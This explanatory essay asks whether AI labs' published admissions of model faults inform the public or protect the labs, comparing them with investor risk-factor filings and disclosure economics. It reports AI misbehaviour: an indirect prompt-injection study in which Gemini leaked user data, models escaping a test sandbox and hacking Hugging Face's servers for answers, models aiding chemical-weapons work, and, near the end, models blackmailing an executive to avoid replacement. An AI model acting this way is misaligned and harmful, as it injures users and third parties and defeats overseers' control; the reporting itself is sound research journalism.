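# Do frontier AI labs' self-critical publications inform the public or shield the labs?

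## What AI companies publish about their own models' faults

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies publish a good deal about their own models' faults, for instance that a model invents facts or that a stranger can trick it into leaking a user's private data. A self-critical publication is any document in which a lab reports faults, dangers or failures of its own models or safeguards. Some are ordinary scientific papers, and others are formal assessments of catastrophic risk close to two hundred pages long.

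Some readers treat these documents as warnings from the people best placed to give them, while others suspect they are legal cover or advertising. People suspect the same of an older kind of corporate admission, the list of "risk factors" that US companies give their investors every year. Researchers have had two decades of those lists to study.

### Papers, system cards, risk reports and incident accounts

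The most familiar form is the research paper, which a lab's scientists often write with university colleagues. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers attacked their company's Gemini models by hiding instructions in material the model would read for a user, such as an email. When an attack worked, Gemini sent the user's private information to the attacker. Defences that stopped simple attacks often failed once the attackers adapted to them. No law requires a lab to publish a paper like this, so the lab decides whether it appears. Academic referees review it only if the researchers submit it to a journal or conference.

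A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, testing and known problems. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported that both models invented answers more often than the older o1 on a set of questions about public figures: 33% of the time for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1. The lab's own staff write the card. Outside testers such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sometimes examine a model before release, but the lab decides how much time and access they get. Labs began publishing system cards voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish some of the same information with each new frontier model.

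In risk reports, which are newer, a lab assesses the combined catastrophic risk from its models and practices and argues for a rating such as "low". Anthropic released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules Anthropic wrote for itself, and said they knew of no comparable document from another lab. They concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a similar structure. For each threat, it describes what the relevant models can do and sets out numbered claims that together must support the rating.

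The findings in such assessments can be quite critical of the models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) highlighted a February 2026 finding that, in some tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons development.

Reviewers have varied from one risk report to the next. Four named Anthropic employees wrote the 2025 pilot report, two colleagues from an internal team reviewed it, and METR reviewed it independently. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they might help someone misuse a model or were commercially sensitive (Anthropic, 2025). Both sets of reviewers saw the full text, and Anthropic asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. The reviewers endorsed the risk rating but had doubts about parts of the argument.

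The February 2026 report received a worse review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, though the claim could still be true. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Nobody commissioned an outside review of the next report, published in August 2026, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to ask for one.

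AI companies also publish accounts of incidents, events in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. The largest so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals turned down. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own models were responsible.

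A fuller account followed in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page post-mortem by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis, released the same day, by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had requested the analysis but limited it to the events of July 7 to 13. Hugging Face had disclosed the hack first, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI would have told the public unprompted.

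Labs also report on harm that people do with their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) consists of case studies of people who abused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. For each case, Anthropic tries to estimate the "uplift", or how much more harm the abuser did with AI than they would have done without it. California requires developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state, but companies choose whether to publish accounts like these.

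### Risk factors in company filings

A risk factor is a warning to investors about something that could make a company's securities lose value. Corporate Compliance Insights traces the idea to 1964, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, advised sellers of speculative securities to describe the main dangers in "short, concise paragraphs". In 1982 the SEC made this a requirement for all offerings.

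Until 2005 the requirement covered documents that companies issue when they sell securities. That year the SEC extended it to the Form 10-K, the annual report that a listed US company files. According to SEC (2005), the commissioners thought the new section would make annual reports more useful to investors and markets, and they wanted companies to be able to reuse the text when they next sold shares. The second reason has more to do with administrative convenience than with warning anyone. Companies had to write the section in plain English and update it each quarter if a risk had changed materially. The SEC exempted small business issuers, though a number of commenters on the proposal objected. Other commenters saw no need for a separate section, since companies already discussed their risks elsewhere in the annual report.

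A common complaint about risk factor sections is that they are boilerplate, with language so general or widely copied that it reveals little about the company using it. "Our systems may fail, and this could harm our business" would suit an airline, a bank or an AI lab equally well. The SEC made the same complaint when it amended the rule for these sections in 2020. According to the National Law Review, it cited "generic, boilerplate risks that could apply to any offering" as one cause of their growing length. The amended rule calls for "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and requires a summary of at most two pages when the section is longer than fifteen.

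Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, thinks this did not work very well. He was a commissioner in 2005 and supported the original rule. In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Risk factors are now on average one of the longest parts of the annual report, and he called them "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". A few months earlier, he told reporters that risk-averse lawyers "dump the kitchen sink in", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Eyes More Limited Corporate Risk Reporting* (2025). After 2020, many companies kept their long sections and added a summary at the top.

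Lawyers have a reason to want long risk sections. If a company has listed a danger that later occurs, it can tell a court that it warned its shareholders, and US law protects some forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026), companies and industry groups told the SEC that the sections had grown because they discourage opportunistic lawsuits, and that their usefulness to shareholders had little to do with it. This explanation deserves some caution, since the same companies were asking for new legal protections in exchange for writing less. Investors who commented on the same proposals wanted the SEC to keep disclosure robust.

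The risk factors in corporate filings are a useful comparison for the labs' publications because in both cases a company describes its own dangers in its own words, knows more than its readers do, and has a stake in how they respond. Companies publish thousands of these filings each year, and researchers can check them against share prices and court rulings. No similar body of evidence exists for system cards.

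The comparison with risk factors has limits. A sizeable listed company has to include risk factors and can mainly choose how vaguely to write them, whereas a lab can usually decide whether to publish at all. Lawyers shape risk factors, while most of the labs' papers and reports are written by researchers, who care what their peers at other labs and universities think of their work. Risk factors are written for investors, so they describe harm to other people mainly as a cost to the company. If a model helped someone build a weapon, the risk factor would concern lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Risk reports are written for governments, journalists, other labs and the public, and they treat the weapon itself as the problem. Risk factors also usually describe what might happen, while much of what labs publish describes what has already happened, in a test or outside one. Anthropic,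 which filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, now produces both kinds of document.

### To inform, to shield or to promote

The labs say they publish to inform. Bowman and colleagues offered their pilot report "in the spirit of showing our work" and hoped that writing it would expose gaps in Anthropic's safety strategy while there was still time to close them.

Some people who hold this view initially doubted it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the company's periodic reports: "At first I was skeptical. It turns out I was wrong." He changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much new and embarrassing information that it had no obligation to reveal, such as filters on its training data that had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Mowshowitz quotes another commentator, Aaron Scher, who thought the errors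 showed that the company was not competent enough to survive superintelligence, but still gave it credit for disclosing them.

Mowshowitz's praise was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. He also found many of the report's arguments unpersuasive, and complained that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objection but kept its conclusion. So he changed his mind about the facts in the report, but not about all of its reasoning. METR's criticism of the February report is similar. Readers can learn a lot from a report even if they would not endorse its risk rating.

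A less charitable explanation is that labs publish to shield themselves. A company that has disclosed a danger can later tell a judge, a regulator or an angry customer that it gave fair warning, and a long technical report makes it look responsible in the meantime. People make this charge most openly about risk factors. In his February speech, Atkins asked whether their main purpose was to inform investors or to build a legal defence. Critics of the labs more often complain about gaps in what they disclose. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, demanded answers from Anthropic about three security incidents, which the company had reported after reviewing 141,006 test runs. A follow-up letter from his office listed questions that Anthropic had "failed to fully answer", including which models and dates the review covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand,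 and how one of its models had tried to obtain funds. Incomplete answers are consistent with guarding against liability, but haste or an unfinished investigation could explain them equally well.

To the extent that Anthropic has answered worries about omission, its answer is the procedure it followed with the 2025 pilot, in which it gave its reasons for every cut and let outside reviewers see what was removed. That answer is weaker for the August 2026 report, which had no outside reviewer and kept at least one incident redacted.

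The loudest critics say that labs publish to promote themselves, and they have mostly criticised Anthropic. They make two charges, which people often conflate: that a frightening description of a model advertises its power, and that fear helps a lab obtain regulation that suits it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, who in October 2025 accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was trying to bend rules to favour the firms they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, not to a technical report. A month later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, criticised Anthropic's report that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. He dismissed it as a dubious study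 meant to scare people into regulating open models out of existence.

The dispute flared up again in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks, who had left the White House, repeated that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. The investor Gavin Baker complained instead that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped turn the public against AI, making business difficult for the whole industry. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that the warnings are advertising. If they have driven the public away and stirred up opposition to data centres, they have been rather poor advertising, though they might still impress corporate customers or legislators.

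In October 2025, Amodei rejected Sacks's accusations and presented Anthropic's position as close to Vice President JD Vance's, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly sided with the company. Amodei gave a more detailed answer in August 2026. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. He did not think that warnings had caused the public's distrust. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

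The exemptions weaken the simplest form of the capture charge, which is that the rules burden small competitors. They do less to answer Sacks's broader objection that a licensing agency would make new models wait for approval. Kahn, who mostly sided with Amodei, granted that large firms find it easier to comply with almost any rule.

If labs published for only one of these reasons, their documents ought to look different, and so should the consequences.

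| | If labs publish to inform | If labs publish to shield themselves | If labs publish to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Named models, dates, failure rates | Broad wording that covers every contingency | Vivid about what models can do, vague about staff mistakes |
| Timing | Soon after the discovery | Before a likely lawsuit, or once an outsider has gone public | Close to a launch, a funding round or a vote |
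| Reader reaction | Readers revise their view of the risk, up or down | Hardly any, since readers learn little | More interest in the product, more support for favoured rules |
| Legal effect | Admissions may help people who sue | Warnings help the company in court | New rules weigh more on rivals |
| Omissions | Few, with reasons that outsiders can check | The faults most likely to create liability | Dull or embarrassing faults that suggest no great power |

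These predictions are tendencies, and some overlap. For example, a lab that wants to inform the public may still withhold details that would help an attacker. The bottom row perhaps separates the accounts best. Admitting to a misconfigured filter does not make a model sound powerful and would not obviously help the lab in court, so such disclosures are hard to explain unless somebody at the lab wanted outsiders to know.

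A single document can also inform readers, help the company defend itself in court, and promote the company. Anthropic's August 2026 report told Mowshowitz things he had not known. If someone sued over a danger it describes, the company could point to the passage and say it had given warning. The report also revealed an unreleased model that Mowshowitz thought was probably the best in the world, and it included a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company, which he read as bragging.

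None of this settles why Anthropic published it, and there may be no single answer, since the researchers who drafted the text, the lawyers who read it and the executives who approved it could each have had their own reasons. A publication's effects also may not match the motives behind it. An accurate failure rate is useful to readers even if the marketing department wanted it published, and a sincere warning may later save the company money in court. Outsiders can check wording, dates, market reactions and court rulings, but they seldom learn the motives unless a lawsuit or leak reveals internal messages.

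## Why a company would publish its own bad news

Economists have asked since the early 1980s why a company would reveal unflattering facts about itself when no law requires it. They usually assume that the company is selfish and knows more than its audience, so their theory covers companies that publish their faults without wanting to inform the public.

### Why silence looks bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the basic idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would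 have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well state the number.

Suppose that several AI labs each know how safe their newest model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and that every score is equally likely. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume a score of 50, so every lab above 50 does better by publishing. Outsiders then assume that a silent lab scores between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so the labs between 25 and 50 publish too. This process, which economists call "unravelling", continues until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. A lab scoring 30 publishes its bad news, even though this lowers outsiders' estimate from 50 to 30, because keeping quiet would lower it further.

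Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product, but cannot falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", as Milgrom called it, and assumes that anything the salesman conceals is very unfavourable. Milgrom pointed out that this only works if the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts.

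He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Suppose a lab runs a hundred comparable tests and publishes ten results. By this logic, readers should assume that the other ninety were no better than the worst of the ten, but they can only do so if they know that the lab ran a hundred tests.

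Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free, governments do not need to require it. He thought broad disclosure laws could do harm. Investors who lose money can sue over a missing fact and search the company's records for evidence, so companies protect themselves by disclosing so much that readers can no longer find what matters. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, made a very similar complaint about risk factors 45 years later. But Grossman wanted readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution", because the unravelling argument fails when disclosure is costly.

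### What keeps companies silent

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory in 1983. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains that this cost could come from producing and verifying the information or from helping competitors. A company with poor news may then stay silent and accept the bad impression this makes, because correcting it would cost too much.

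Some disclosures hurt a company's competitive position more than others. If a lab announces that a new training method works, rivals can copy it. They gain much less from learning that the lab misconfigured a data filter, so fear of competitors is a weak excuse for hiding that sort of mistake.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any news. If a lab doesn't say whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, the lab may have found that the model can, or may never have tested it.

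A little uncertainty of this kind can let labs hide a lot of bad news. Suppose publishing is free, but one lab in sixteen has no test results and cannot prove it. Of the other fifteen, three will typically score below 20. If those three stay silent, outsiders see four silent labs, one with an expected score of 50 and three that average 10. They therefore assume a score of 20 for each, so no lab scoring below 20 has a reason to publish. If one lab in four had no results, every lab scoring below about 33 would stay silent.

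All of this assumes that outsiders can check what a company publishes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied messages that nobody can check, which economists call "cheap talk". They found that a self-interested sender reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose a lab wants outsiders to believe that its model is 10 points safer than it is, but no more, because a larger exaggeration would backfire when something went wrong. Outsiders would not believe an exact score from this lab, since they know it wants to exaggerate. In a simple version of the theory, it can send at most two meaningful messages, "below 30" and "above 30". A lab scoring exactly 30 would like outsiders to believe 40. The low message makes them expect 15 and the high one makes them expect 65. Both are 25 points off, so the lab has no reason to prefer either.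 Labs with lower scores prefer the low message, and labs with higher scores prefer the high one.

If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its messages would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel showed that messages can be more precise when the two sides want similar things. The ratings in labs' risk reports, such as "low", are similarly coarse, though a lab might also choose a coarse rating because it is unsure about the risk.

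### A worked example

The effect of costs and penalties is easier to see with numbers. Suppose again that every safety score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that publishing costs a lab the equivalent of 10 points. The example rests on several assumptions:

- Each lab knows its own score, and outsiders know that it does.
- Anything a lab publishes is true, and outsiders believe it.
- Outsiders value a lab at the score they expect its model to have.
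- The people running the lab care only about this valuation, minus any costs or penalties.
- The costs are the same for every lab.

Let t be the score above which labs publish. Silent labs then have scores between 0 and t, so outsiders value them at t/2. A lab scoring exactly t gets t − 10 if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent. These must be equal, so t is 20. A lab scoring 15 stays silent, because it would get 5 by publishing and gets 10 by not publishing.

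| Situation | Payoff from publishing at the threshold | Payoff from silence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free | t | t/2 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 | t − 10 | t/2 | 20 |
| Publishing also creates 5 of expected legal cost | t − 15 | t/2 | 30 |
| Publishing costs 10, and silent managers expect a penalty of 4 | t − 10 | t/2 − 4 | 12 |
| The same, but investors expect 4 in damages from a silent lab | t − 10 | t/2 + 4 − 4 | 20 |

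Publishing could create a legal cost if an admission gave evidence to people who want to sue the lab. An extra cost of 5 raises the threshold for publishing by 10, because the labs that newly fall silent are better than the ones already silent, so they raise the silent group's average and make silence more attractive. If the cost were 50 or more, no lab would publish.

A penalty for silence has the opposite effect. In the example, it falls on the managers personally, perhaps as damage to their careers when someone discovers what they hid, and outsiders ignore it when they value the lab. This is fairly realistic for US shareholder lawsuits. *Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2023) cites a study of settlements in which individual officers and directors contributed nothing in 98% of cases. Insurers usually paid at least part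 of the settlement, so managers probably worried most about their future employment.

The last row assumes that investors expect to win compensation by suing if hidden news comes out. They will therefore pay more for shares in a silent company, which makes silence more rewarding for its managers. Schantl and Wagenhofer call this the insurance effect and contrast it with the deterrence effect of penalties. They think the tension between the two helps explain why some studies find that the risk of lawsuits increases disclosure while others find that it reduces it. In that row, the two effects cancel exactly.

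The labs as a group would be better off if they could all commit to silence. Outsiders value them at 50 on average whether or not they publish, but when publishing costs 10, four-fifths of them still do it, which lowers the average payoff by 8 points. Smith makes the same point about companies in general, and adds that disclosure may still benefit society.

### Warning early to limit lawsuits

In the example, the labs with the worst scores stay silent, but managers of listed companies release bad news fairly often. Smith cites a 2020 finding by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that standard theories of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers forecast bad earnings. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for being forthcoming and others worry about being sued.

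Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, made the best-known argument that companies disclose bad news early to protect themselves from lawsuits. Bad earnings will come out when the company reports its results. If managers knew earlier and kept quiet, people who bought shares in the meantime can say that the company misled them. An early warning leaves less time for people to buy at an inflated price and makes it harder to accuse the managers of hiding something.

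Skinner looked at earnings disclosures by a random sample of 93 NASDAQ companies between 1981 and 1990. The companies made about one voluntary disclosure for every ten quarterly earnings announcements. Managers with good news tended to give a figure or range for the year's earnings per share, while those with bad news tended to describe the current quarter in words. Only 25% of companies facing large negative earnings news warned investors voluntarily, according to a summary of Skinner's results by Billings, an accounting researcher at New York University.

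Skinner complicated the argument in a follow-up, *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), where he found that voluntary disclosures were more common in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that did not. He attributed this to managers having more reason to warn when the news is worse. Since worse news also tends to attract lawsuits, a simple comparison can make warnings look harmful even if they help.

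Later evidence suggests that managers see value in early warnings. Billings, Cedergren and Dube (2021) found in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* that after a lawsuit, managers forecast bad news more often and earlier, and good news less often and later. This doesn't show whether the warnings protect companies in court.

Fear of lawsuits may also fail to make companies disclose their worst news. Schantl and Wagenhofer consider an entrepreneur who is selling her company. She discloses very bad news for fear of a penalty, but hides extremely bad news because the higher sale price is worth more to her than avoiding the penalty. If labs behaved like this, the public would hear about serious problems but not the worst ones.

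### How well the theory fits AI labs

A lab chooses what to study as well as what to publish. In Dye's theory, as Smith presents it, a company lacks information only by chance. But a lab that expects a bad result can decide not to run the test, and then it has nothing to conceal. Penalties for withholding results could make labs more likely to do this, since only labs that ran the test can be punished. Outsiders also rarely know how many tests a lab ran, so they cannot apply Milgrom's scepticism properly. Milgrom saw this gap and suggested studying a buyer who doesn't know how many facts the salesman has.

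Few outsiders can replicate a lab's results. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but they cannot inspect the training data or try a model that the lab uses only internally. Much of a risk report is therefore closer to cheap talk than to a claim that anyone can check. It is not pure cheap talk, since a leak or a lawsuit could expose a false statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into work on verifiable claims and work on cheap talk in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel, and labs' publications seem to fall between the two. The claims are easier to trust when outside reviewers see the full text, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report.

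Grossman also proposed warranties as a remedy for claims that are hard to check. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but can easily see when it breaks down. If the seller refuses to cover breakdowns, the buyer can guess that the car is unreliable. A lab could similarly promise to pay for certain harms its models cause. This would work best for harms that are easy to trace, but it is often difficult to establish how much an AI model contributed to, for example, a cyberattack.

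The theory also assumes that everyone agrees about which news is good, which is often untrue for AI labs. News that a model can break into well-defended computer networks may alarm a regulator but convince an investor that the model is valuable. If a lab cares mostly about investors, unravelling pushes it to reveal its model's most frightening capabilities, since silence would suggest a weak model. The lab might exaggerate them if nobody could check. This is the promotional explanation of labs' warnings in economic terms.

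Finally, readers have to notice when a company stays silent and hold it against the company. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* presents a theory in which share prices do not fully reflect what silence implies, so companies are under less pressure to disclose and do less of it. People who read system cards probably miss omissions even more often than investors do, because they have no regular schedule of results to check the cards against. Readers who dismiss everything a lab publishes as marketing also weaken the pressure, because a lab gains nothing from them by being candid.

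The theory is fairly clear that labs have more reason to publish bad news when they lose little by publishing, when outsiders know which tests they ran and can check the results, and when the people who decide to hide something suffer for it. But it cannot show which incentive dominates at a particular lab. In the examples above, labs scoring below 20 stay silent if they lose 10 by publishing, and they also stay silent if they lose nothing by publishing but one lab in sixteen has no results. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know what the lab had found and what it expected to lose by publishing, and labs rarely reveal either.

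## How specific the disclosures are

Outsiders can at least check how detailed a lab's publications are. Accounting researchers have measured this in company filings. Some count the details specific to one company, while others measure how much of the wording also appears in other companies' documents.

### Counting names, dates and sums

The SEC tells companies to avoid risk factors that any other company could have written. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes an SEC reviewer's objection to a warning by Eagle Materials, a building materials supplier, that economic conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. The reviewer could not see why this risk was "unique to you and your business".

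Hope and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. They compare the sentence "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" with "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier". Thousands of companies could have written the version about segments. What makes the other version informative is its names, so the formula counts names and similar details:

specificity = number of specific entities ÷ number of words

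An entity is a person, place, organisation, percentage, sum of money, time or date. Software finds the entities, and the score is the number of entities divided by the number of words, excluding common filler words such as "the" and "our". The sentence about China has two entities, China and Microsoft. It has six words once "our", "on" and "for" are left out, so it scores 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The sentence about segments has no entities, so it scores zero.

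Real risk factors score much lower than 0.33. Across 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, the average was 0.054, or about five specific entities per hundred words. The risk factors were less specific than the rest of the report. Companies wrote longer risk sections over these years, but the number of specific details grew more slowly than the number of words.

To check the formula, the researchers asked senior accounting undergraduates and doctoral students to rate 95 risk factor sections from 1 ("not specific at all") to 5 ("very specific"). The sections included 19 from each fifth of the formula's ranking. The average rating fell steadily from the top fifth to the bottom. Across individual sections, the correlation between the students' ratings and the formula was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

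A correlation of 0.51 is decent but not close agreement, and means that the formula accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The test was also slightly circular, because students who followed the example sentences in their instructions would have looked for much the same things as the software. The example marked "very specific" named Google, Microsoft's Bing and the United States and gave a percentage, while the one marked "not specific at all" had no names or figures.

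Hope and colleagues also found that companies that spent more on research, as a share of their assets, wrote less specific risk factors. They used research spending as a proxy for how much a company could lose if competitors learned its secrets, so the result fits the theory that companies say less when disclosure helps their rivals. But research-heavy companies may also have fewer firm dates and sums to give because their products are unfinished.

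AI labs spend heavily on research, so given this finding, we would expect their disclosures to be vague, at least about their training methods. Rivals gain less from learning about a lab's faults than about its training methods.

The researchers' examples show what the formula counts and what it misses. In one of the specific sections, a manufacturer in Portland, Oregon, disclosed that the soil and groundwater at its plant were contaminated, gave the sum it had set aside on a particular date, and named the state clean-up programme it had joined. In the section chosen to illustrate low specificity, Tennant, another manufacturer, warned that some of its components came from a single supplier but named neither the components nor the supplier. Tennant did list the materials it depended on, including steel, rubber and lead, but the formula does not count those.

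### Measuring shared wording

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, looked instead for language that companies have in common. They studied the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies from 42 countries outside the United States. For each country, they kept four-word phrases that appeared in 60% to 80% of the reports. They excluded more common phrases because these were mostly wording required by regulators or ordinary English such as "as a result of". Their boilerplate measure is the share of a report's words in sentences containing at least one of the phrases they kept. It averaged about 7%.

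A text can be specific and still be full of boilerplate. For example, "There can be no assurance that our Ohio plant will reopen by March 2027" opens with a stock phrase but gives a place and a date. Lang and Stice-Lawrence's conclusions did not change when they excluded sentences with informative numbers from their boilerplate count.

They also used cosine similarity to measure how closely each report resembled those of similar-sized companies in the same industry. This method compares how often two texts use each word. Each text's word counts form a list, or vector, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For "company makes cars" and "company makes aircraft", the dot product is 2, because the texts share two words, and each vector has length √3, so the score is 2 ÷ (√3 × √3), or 0.67. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common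 to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions, in any order.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence treat a high score as a virtue, which they call comparability. If two banks describe their loans in the same terms, an investor can more easily see which bank has the riskier loans. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (McClane, 2019) uses almost the same statistic to measure boilerplate, which McClane mostly regards as a fault. Both interpretations are reasonable, since companies can end up with shared wording by describing similar things consistently or by copying a competitor's document without much thought.

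AI labs' system cards are hard to compare. If every lab ran the same tests and reported them in the same format, the cards would become more standardised and more useful. A similarity score would therefore not show whether a lab was being candid or hiding something.

### What text studies find in company filings

US annual reports have become longer and vaguer. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined 75,991 of them from 1996 to 2013. The median length roughly doubled over that period, to almost 50,000 words. The median report had about 51 specific terms per thousand words. Specificity fell by about 0.7 terms per thousand words each year, even after adjusting for changes in the companies' size, debts and losses.

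In the median American report, 29% of the words were in sentences with boilerplate phrases. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found 7% abroad, but the two studies used different rules for choosing phrases, so American companies may not copy four times as much.

Risk factors, the valuation of assets and companies' internal controls accounted for virtually all of the growth in length. Dyer and colleagues also found that companies to which a new requirement was less relevant often complied with text that was especially high in boilerplate. A company with little to report still has to write something, and it is easiest to repeat what other companies have written.

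When a company first sells shares to the public, its lawyers usually start drafting the prospectus from text used in recent deals in the same industry and revise it as they learn more about the company, according to McClane, a law professor. He compared 2,751 US share offerings between 1996 and 2015 with other offerings in the same industry during the preceding year. The average similarity was 32% for risk factors and 47% for the whole prospectus. McClane interprets these scores as the percentage of text that is identical, which is slightly imprecise because two documents can use the same words without sharing a sentence.

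His main example is Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, whose risk factors scored 50%. Its prospectus listed types of competitors, such as furniture stores and department stores, but did not mention Overstock.com, a close rival. Wayfair's shares fell more than 11% on the day analysts pointed this out, and investors sued. Hope and colleagues cite the lawsuit as evidence that investors care about specific names, although a court later dismissed it.

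McClane found that when a prospectus contained 10% more boilerplate, legal fees were about $65,000 lower on average, but the company typically sold its shares too cheaply and gave up as much as $5 million to $6 million. He does not claim to have proved that boilerplate caused the losses. He thinks the best explanation for its survival is that it replaces investigation, letting a company obscure sensitive facts or cut its own inquiries short if it accepts a lower share price. Writing a specific warning forces lawyers to ask questions, and the company may also learn from the answers.

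Few companies warned about AI in these filings until recently. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to more than 43% in reports for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

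The search was accurate. Of the 385 matches the researchers checked by hand, only two were not about AI. But a mention can be very slight. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, mentioned AI in brackets, as one of the tools hackers might use against it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the warnings of 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology companies. They concluded that companies of all kinds relied on broad boilerplate, and that the big technology companies tended to blame other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in building it. The researchers made this judgement from reading 444 sentences. They acknowledge that they had no systematic measure of boilerplate and suggest developing one.

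They also found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities in these 50 filings. One was from Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's safety reports discuss whether its models could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, but Alphabet seems to have left this danger out of its filing to investors. Companies only have to tell investors about risks to the business, which probably explains much of the difference.

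### Applying the count to AI labs

The count below applies the specificity formula to a few short passages from the labs' publications. It is an illustration, not a survey, since the labs have published thousands of pages.

In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic tested whether AI models would turn against the company using them. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Each model had a harmless business goal, then faced either replacement by a newer model or a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction. In the best-known test, a model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Fortune (2025) reported that in a more extreme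 scenario, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to the executive's death.

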